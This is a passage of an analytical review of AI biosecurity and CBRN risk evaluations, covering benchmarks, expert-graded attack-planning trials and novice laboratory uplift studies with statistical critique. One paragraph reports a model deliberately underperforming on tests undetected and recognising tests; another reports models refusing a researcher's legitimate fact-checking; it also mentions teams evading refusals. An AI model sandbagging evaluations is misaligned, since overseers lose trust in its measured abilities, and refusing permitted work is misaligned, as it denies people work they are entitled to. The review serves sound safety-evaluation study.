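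The first, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and the hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported it. No model can have memorised the answers, which is an advantage over questions drawn from the literature. However, the sample is small. If each of the 21 results counted as a single yes-or-no prediction, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

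EUREKA-Bench asks a model to develop a new method for making predictions in computational biology, for example about protein stability. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. The company reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for. The benchmark measures inventiveness on harmless problems with checkable answers, so OpenAI treats the result as a proxy.

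Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, ran the third test. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms and check its own results, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further instructions once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, very different from the circumstances of the novice in OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be worrying.

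Alongside these tests, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts into novel threats. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. Their judgment is therefore much better evidence about that kind of attacker than about what a determined specialist could get from the model.

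OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but not the Critical one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level tests. He doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but could not confidently rule it out.

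Eleven days before GPT-6.2's release, OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI explains in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that benchmarks based on figures from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work, because scientists choose those figures for publication. The tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and include microscope images and instrument readings, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that models still fall short on some of the work. OpenAI built the benchmark to measure usefulness to scientists and set no danger threshold for it, but a model that can interpret messy results for a drug company can presumably also do so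 for people who intend harm.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a smaller test from the company Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics, gave models the evidence available at the time, and withheld what the laboratory did next. It marked each answer against 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, each plus or minus about seven or eight percentage points. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

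### What a score can establish

A low score is much stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain test would be passed by 99% of models that could give a novice serious help and 90% of models that could not. A tester who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 52% after a pass and about 9% after a fail. A pass barely changes the estimate because almost every model passes, whether or not it is dangerous.

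A fail carries that much weight only if an attacker needs the tested ability and the testers got the model's best performance. LabBench illustrates the second condition. When Reilly and colleagues gave the models one-sentence hints, the models often turned out to have the knowledge they had failed to use. A person who knows enough to supply such a hint could therefore get more out of a model than its score suggests.

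A developer that wants to rely on a low score now also has to rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection under test conditions that pushed it to evade monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz raised deliberate underperformance as a possible reason for the newer model's flat biology results. He offered no direct evidence, and the small changes on SecureBio's tests are also consistent with the two models having similar ability.

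A high score does not show that a novice could use the ability. The VCT's questions are clearly posed and include the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to work out what to ask. The model's answer may also be wrong. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given participants incorrect advice. This is consistent with o3's VCT result, also from 2025, in which it outscored 94% of virologists but missed more than half the questions.

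Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, introduced a long review of this gap in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers benchmarks, trials with human participants, and research on safeguards, and sets out the work still needed to connect scores to risk. Turner used AI agents to check his facts and statistics, but nearly every model refused part of the work because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

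Beam's developers describe the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. SecureBio combines its knowledge tests with multi-step tasks, measurements of refusals, and manual assessments by its own virologists. In one multi-step test, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, where a score above 100% means it outperformed the published tool. This test is much closer to real work than answering questions, but the model worked alone at a computer, so the result does not show how much a beginner would gain from having it.

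People still disagree about what a developer should do when its model passes every test. The developer could treat high scores as sufficient reason for safeguards, because better evidence takes months to collect and a mistake could do great harm. But every strong model would then count as dangerous, including those that would give a novice little real help, and legitimate biologists would have to work around the restrictions. This tradeoff seems reasonable for an API model, since the developer can relax the safeguards later. The choice is harder for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards, so the developer can't rely on them in place of knowing how much the model helps.

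### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Developers publish far less about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons than about biological ones. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 covers biology and chemistry together, but the headings for the High-level and Critical-level tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* mention only biology. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum describes eight tests of biological and chemical risk, none of which has chemistry in its title. It lists medicinal chemistry separately, among the model's beneficial abilities. OpenAI has no radiological or nuclear thresholds against which to judge test results.

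Secrecy is probably part of the reason companies say so little about nuclear tests. A realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge may require classified information, which a company can't publish and may not be allowed to hold. Outsiders therefore have to judge a "CBRN" verdict mostly on evidence from biology. That evidence is a poor substitute because the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, and a virology score doesn't measure whether a model could help with that.

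## Experts grade attack plans written with and without AI

Unlike automated tests, planning trials involve people using the model. Some participants get an AI model and the internet, others get only the internet, and all write a plan for an attack or answer questions about how to prepare one. Specialists then grade the plans and answers, often without knowing who had the model. Nobody carries out the plans, so the trials don't need a laboratory, and developers can run them even for weapons that they could never let participants try to make.

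### The early trials

RAND ran one of the first such trials, using models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports on 15 small teams that planned a biological attack over seven weeks, each member working at most 80 hours. The main comparison covers 12 of the teams. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models, which RAND did not name.

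Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, √(biology × operations). A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

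Plans written with AI averaged 3.30 for viability, compared with 3.52 for plans written without it. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory.

However, twelve plans are too few for a precise estimate. RAND's test statistic implies a margin of error of about one point either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet, so their results partly reflect the model's safeguards.

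Two of the other three teams had little background in biology or AI, and they produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans despite having a model. The third team, which was experienced in getting around refusals, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. But only four specialists graded that plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to its own reading rather than the model, and concluded that team composition probably mattered more than access to AI.

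OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group got GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other half got only the internet. They worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, and specialists graded the answers blind. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. The experts had a version of the model that answered without refusing, while the students had the ordinary one, so refusals may explain some of the difference in gains.

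Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests, because running many tests will produce a few "significant" results by luck. Five measures on five tasks in two groups would make 50 tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

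Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the main objection to OpenAI's analysis was the correction. He also thought both studies' conclusions were overstated. RAND tested whether people could write a plan and OpenAI tested whether they could find information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to OpenAI's count of how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. He argued that how one person performs alone in a few hours is weak evidence of what a group could do with plenty of time and room for trial and error.

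OpenAI had partly conceded the statistical point. Standard methods are designed to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there, but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be much worse. With 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects. On the fairest reading, GPT-4 without refusals probably helped the experts a little, but nobody knew whether a gain of that size mattered.

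### Anthropic's trials

In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial of its Claude 3 model with 30 participants in three groups and found no significant uplift. By July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, it credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. (OpenAI's was then 18 months old.)

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, had reached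 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with them.

That caution was justified, because a ratio is very sensitive to a small denominator. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.8. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

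Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an update to RAND's result, because the designs were similar and the models had improved. The comparison is reasonable, but RAND's models had safeguards and Anthropic's did not, so some of the change in results may come from removing refusals.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two more trials with people, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, graders in the second trial found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. By June, Anthropic was treating its newest model, Mythos 5, as past the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds, so another trial showing that beginners write better plans with Claude would change little. MCNAIR,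 which reviewed the company's assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that the open question is now whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. It urged Anthropic to do more evaluations with people.

### Amazon's three groups

Amazon's CBRN threshold requires "material" uplift but doesn't specify how much uplift counts as material. In July 2026 Amazon published a trial that used a fixed rule to decide this. The trial covered all four CBRN fields and tested a model that Amazon had not yet released.

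Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to the trial. Over 2,000 registered, and the results cover 527 of them. Amazon excluded people who knew enough to manage without a model's advice and, except in the nuclear field, people with too little technical education to act on it. The results therefore don't apply to specialists or, outside the nuclear field, to complete beginners.

Participants in each field worked in one of three groups. The first group wrote a plan with only the internet on one day and revised it with the model on a second day. The second group wrote a plan with only the internet, and the third wrote one with the model from the start. Amazon estimated how much the model helped people write a new plan by comparing the third group's plans with all the plans written without it. It estimated how much the model helped people revise a plan by comparing the first group's plans from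 the first and second days.

At least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff removed remarks that would have revealed this. If two graders differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points or more on a probability, Amazon brought in another grader. Grades for a single plan could therefore differ by much more than the gains Amazon was looking for, though averaging over dozens of plans reduces the effect of these differences.

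In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could come from the model, four more hours of work, or a night's sleep. Both comparisons also use the first group's first-day plans. If those plans happened to be unusually poor, the model would look more helpful for both writing and revising. Requiring a gain in both comparisons therefore protects less against luck than two separate experiments would.

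### The rule for material uplift

Graders scored the plans on several measures, such as technical accuracy and likelihood of success. Amazon would find material uplift in a field if at least one measure met two conditions, for both new and revised plans. The difference between plans written with and without AI had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. The gain from AI also had to be at least 10% of the scale (one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on a probability).

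In an invented example, new plans average 4.0 for accuracy without the model and 5.3 with it, and revision raises the average from 4.0 to 4.7. Both differences are statistically significant. The 1.3-point gain for new plans is large enough, but the 0.7-point gain for revised plans is not, so the measure fails.

The size condition keeps a trivial gain from counting as important in a very large trial, and the significance condition guards against a lucky group in a small one. Requiring both comparisons makes the rule much stricter and is its most debatable part, because an attacker needs only one kind of help. If a model makes new plans much better but doesn't improve existing ones, an attacker can start from scratch.

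Amazon also applied three supporting criteria. It asked whether at least 10% of the model-assisted work was at expert level, whether the model had given technical instructions in most cases, and whether the plans seemed reliable enough to work. Under its procedure, Amazon finds uplift overall only if a field meets these criteria as well as the main rule.

| Field | Plans written or revised with the model | Share rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery (and cut-off) | Material uplift, according to Amazon |
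|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% (55%) | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% (26%) | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% (7%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% (17%) | No |

Only the radiological field met the rule. Amazon found no material uplift in the biological and nuclear fields. In the chemical field, the model improved the operational side of revised plans by close to the required amount, but it did not improve the scientific side.

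The expert-level ratings were different, with all four fields far above the 10% cut-off. Chemical plans even had a slightly higher share than radiological ones, 69% against 68%. The two results are compatible because graders gave the expert rating only to work done with the model. Without a control group, the rating can't show whether participants with the internet alone would have done as well. A company that reported only this measure could have announced expert-level help in every field, and a reader might easily have mistaken that for uplift.

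In at least one field, the model had statistically significant effects on both new and revised plans, but in opposite directions. A trial that measured only one of these effects would have given a misleading picture of how the model affected its users' plans.

### Checking the numbers

Amazon gives a total of 527, which it calls "participants" in some places and "red teams" in others, but the group sizes it lists add up to 531. The difference of four is too small to affect the results.

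Amazon lists 46 technical and 32 operational specialists as graders, which makes 78, but gives a total of 67. The separate counts probably include some people twice. Amazon lists 11 technical specialists for the radiological field and 11 for the nuclear field, and says that these were largely the same people. If all 11 worked on both, the total is 67.

The radiological result is harder to reconcile with the main rule, which requires gains in both new and revised plans. Amazon's summary table marks the field as having met the rule, but the text reports significant gains only in the technical scores of new plans and names no measure on which revised plans also passed. The caption of the main figure repeats that a measure reaches the highest risk level only if both comparisons are significant. For the radiological field, Amazon recommends investigating the help the model gave with new plans.

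Either the text leaves out a result for revised plans, or Amazon counted the field as meeting the rule based on new plans alone. In the second case, no field would have met the rule as written, and Amazon would have acted on its own judgment instead. That decision would still have been sensible, because a significant gain in new plans is a good reason to add safeguards whether or not revised plans improved.

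### Mitigation and retest

In response, Amazon added training examples aimed at the kinds of help it had found and updated the system that screens requests and answers. It retested the model under the same framework and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper's conclusion describes the retest in one sentence, without scores or group sizes.

The retest is evidence about residual risk. It doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying ability.

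An earlier Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a very similar uplift study, which the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran with nearly 800 participants. The study found meaningful uplift in the radiological field and none above the threshold in the other three, and Amazon added filters and monitoring. The two publications may well describe the same trial, but neither says so, and the numbers of participants differ.

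Krishna and colleagues conclude that Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the overall CBRN threshold, but they don't explain how they combined the results from the four fields. Amazon's framework refers to help with producing and deploying "a CBRN weapon", so substantial help with one kind would seem to be enough to cross the threshold, even if scores in the other fields were low.

They also write that the results in the other three fields confirm that Amazon's existing safety systems work. That makes sense only if those systems were on during the study, in which case the low scores describe only the model with those protections.

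Nova 2.0 Lite also beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, scoring 29%, but it fell below the threshold for biology in the human study.

### How much the verdict depends on the cut-offs

The developers' cut-offs lead to very different verdicts on similar results, so "no material uplift" can mean quite different things. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by 38 percentage points, almost four times the gain that Amazon's size condition requires, but its uplift of 2.53 fell within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which is 9.8% of the range and just short of Amazon's 10%. RAND's data could not rule out a gain of about that size. These comparisons are rough because the trials used different tasks and marking schemes.

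Amazon's criterion for reliability depends even more on the choice of threshold. For each field, Amazon used a database to calculate how often past plots or thefts had succeeded, then compared that rate with its graders' estimates for plans written with the model. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to the use of a weapon, compared with 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%), so the threshold was much lower for radiological plans. With a single threshold of 10% for all fields, the chemical field would have passed this part of the test as well, while at 25% every field would have failed.

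Past success rates are an odd standard. A model could exceed the rate with only slightly plausible plans if that kind of attack has nearly always failed, and could give substantial help yet stay below it if such attacks have often succeeded. The rates are also based on very few cases. No radiological plot in the database had caused casualties on the scale Amazon was concerned with, so Amazon based the radiological cut-off on one smaller incident.

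The results also depend on who grades the plans. Technical specialists gave the biological plans a 7% chance of delivery on average, while operational specialists gave them 25%, one point below the cut-off. Amazon used the lower of the two estimates in every field. This is defensible because a plan must work both scientifically and operationally, but it makes a safety test more likely to find no danger. The radiological estimates were 23% and 25%, both well above that field's cut-off, so that part of the radiological finding doesn't depend on which estimate Amazon used.

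### What graders can't see

Graders estimated each plan's chance of working from a written document, and no one can check their estimates against outcomes. Two graders may agree because they are both right or because they share a mistaken belief about what is difficult.

Amazon also asked its graders to judge each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This lets researchers see where a model helps, but a gain at a late stage does little for an attacker who would fail at an earlier one. Since one measure was enough to satisfy the main rule, a field could in principle show material uplift because of a stage that few attackers would reach. The estimates for whole plans are a partial check on this.

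Written plans may also overstate how much the model helps. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 gave longer answers with more relevant details, but it could not tell whether they knew more or had only written more down. Someone using a search engine may find a detail and not record it. Blind grading doesn't solve this, because graders reward the detail. A plan also doesn't show whether its writer understood it or would notice if the model had made a mistake.

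Other omissions could make a model look less useful than it is. Amazon's participants had six hours to write a new plan, while an attacker might have months to question a model and check its answers. An attacker could also go back to the model each time something went wrong in the practical work, and grading a plan written beforehand doesn't measure that help. Measuring it requires people to do the work, so researchers have also run laboratory trials with harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

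## Novices with AI at a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies published in 2026 tested what novices could do with the leading AI models of mid-2025. In one, novices working at a screen answered several times as many biology questions correctly with AI as with the internet alone. In the other, only about one novice in seventeen finished the main sequence of practical tasks in a laboratory, and AI made no clear difference. The two studies used much the same models, so the results probably differ mostly because of the tasks and how the researchers measured success.

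### At a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

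Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked through 206 written and multiple-choice tasks from six tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Because each person worked under both conditions, one unusually good test-taker could not skew the result much. The other 47 participants had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each usually did a single long task on a computer, and the researchers decided at random whether that person got AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

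Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so it overstates the gain if read as a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy without AI was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" that the researchers report. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large uplift.

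On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while expert virologists without AI averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices on the Virology Capabilities Test had up to 90. The extra time weakens the claim that AI raised novices above expert level, but it can't explain why novices did better with AI, because those without AI had the same time limit.

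Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI and 32.5% for experts. The synergy measure (the joint score divided by the better of person alone and AI alone) was therefore about 0.51, meaning that novices with AI scored about half as high as the models alone. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

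The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. The novices may also have scored higher because some of the questions were available online. A few participants found questions from the test posted in full, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early.

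AI also did not help on one long virology task, where participants averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which may have removed the part of the work where a model would have helped most. They had also accidentally left a section out of the instructions.

Ten people supplied all the answers on six of the eight tests, so the study is better evidence about the questions than about novices in general. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have used AI better than most beginners would. Participants also knew when they had AI. The researchers point out that hourly pay without a performance bonus gave people little reason to cheat. It may also have given them little reason to persevere with hard questions on days without AI, which would exaggerate the uplift.

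Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so it includes everyone who did not mention a problem. Some of them may never have asked for anything the safeguards would have blocked.

### In a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran its trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half had a background in biological subjects, so the group was more experienced than the ten people who answered most of the questions in the screen study.

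An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using materials the organisers had assessed as low-risk. The laboratory held everything they needed, but nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

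Participants in the laboratory study used models without safety classifiers, whereas those in the screen study used models with safeguards. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to explain the weaker result in the laboratory.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

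So few people finished that one or two of them can change the overall result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the headline might have been that AI helped novices slightly instead of failing to help them.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

The p-value for the main result was 0.76, so the trial gave no good evidence of a benefit, but this does not show that no benefit exists. How strongly the result counts against a benefit depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability of getting a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It falls when very few people in either group succeed, because there are then too few successes to compare.

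Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than the researchers and their advisers expected. At the completion rate seen without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling.

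If AI had doubled novices' odds of finishing, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial of this size would miss an effect that large nearly two times in three. A standard approximation suggests that detecting it with 90% power would take roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as Active Site had.

The trial was still informative about larger effects. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict its results. The median forecast was a completion rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants with AI would have finished, but only four did. Any help the models gave was much smaller than most of the forecasters had expected.

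The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. There were only 17 of them, so the comparison between groups is rough. Still, it is odd that the people who know laboratory work best were the most optimistic about beginners. They may have forgotten how much they had to learn when they started.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a later trial found completion rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory completion rates would thus roughly double the forecasters' original estimate of the risk, presumably because an outbreak depends on much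 else besides laboratory skill, and because their definition included accidents.

### A study of ten people

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five attempted a harmless three-day procedure with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five with the internet alone. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A laboratory analysis confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product.

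With five people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result only if at least four more people succeed with AI than without it. AI would therefore have had to turn near-total failure into near-total success. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and the procedure was easy enough for most people to complete without AI.

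The Los Alamos researchers concluded that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do with a model at each stage, including their mistakes. These records can include problems that a completion rate doesn't capture. In an early version of the study, for example, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

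This is good advice for anyone who wants to know how a model helps or misleads people, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether its model crosses a threshold, such as giving novices "meaningful" or "significant" help. The researchers wrote that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, but that developer does, and ten detailed case histories can't show how large the help is. Hong and colleagues partly combined the two approaches by counting how many of their 153 participants finished and following their progress through the intermediate steps.

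### Signs of partial progress

In Active Site's trial, the group with AI had a higher success rate than the group without it on four of the five tasks: 82% against 78%, 69% against 55%, 18% against 12%, and 10% against 7%. On the other task, the group with AI did slightly worse, at 16% against 18%.

The 14-point gap is the most striking of these, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap widened to 80% against 63%, with a p-value of 0.025. Across the whole trial, people with AI succeeded at this task about six days sooner. This is the best evidence of uplift for any single task, but it shouldn't carry too much weight. Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, and a Bonferroni correction for four of them would require a p-value below 0.0125. Counting only regular attenders can also mislead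 if having AI affected who kept coming.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks as a whole, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, it suggests that AI most likely gave a modest benefit and that a very large one was improbable.

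The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because a person who drops out at one step is missing from all the later ones. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

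Small gains like these can matter a good deal when someone has to complete several tasks in a row. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of finishing the whole sequence is the product of the chances for its parts. In a hypothetical example with three independent tasks, a person with a 40% chance of completing each one has a 6.4% chance of completing all three. If AI raises each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three almost doubles, to 12.5%. A modest improvement on each task could therefore produce a substantial improvement overall, but the trial was too small to show whether that happened.

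### Why the two results differ

The two results conflict less than they first appear to when both are expressed as multiples of the starting rate. With a starting accuracy of 5%, the lower end of the screen study's interval is about 2.4 times that accuracy. The upper end of Active Site's interval for a typical task is 2.6 times the starting success rate. The ranges just overlap, but this is only a rough check because the studies measured such different outcomes.

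The larger reason is probably that a person at a screen can get full marks by copying a correct answer without understanding it. In the laboratory, participants had to frame their own questions, recognise good advice and then carry it out. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often lacked the knowledge to do the first two.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this, and neither did people who uploaded more images. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

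### Unskilled hands or bad advice

One popular explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If an experienced biologist can't write down how to do something, a model trained on text may not be able to teach it. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated online videos as more helpful than any single model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text.

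*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues more broadly that assessments of AI put too much weight on knowledge that people can write down. A weapons programme also needs tacit knowledge, the ability to combine many stages of work, and an organisation that lasts. On this view, even a clear success in a trial like Active Site's would be weak evidence that AI could help a weapons programme, because the participants practised separate tasks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

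Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, based on examples of what the models could explain. Active Site's trial is a reason for caution about that inference, because very few novices finished the core tasks even with help from models that outscored experts on written tests. The trial doesn't refute the conclusion, however, because a determined person could spend far more than the trial's 156 hours on the work.

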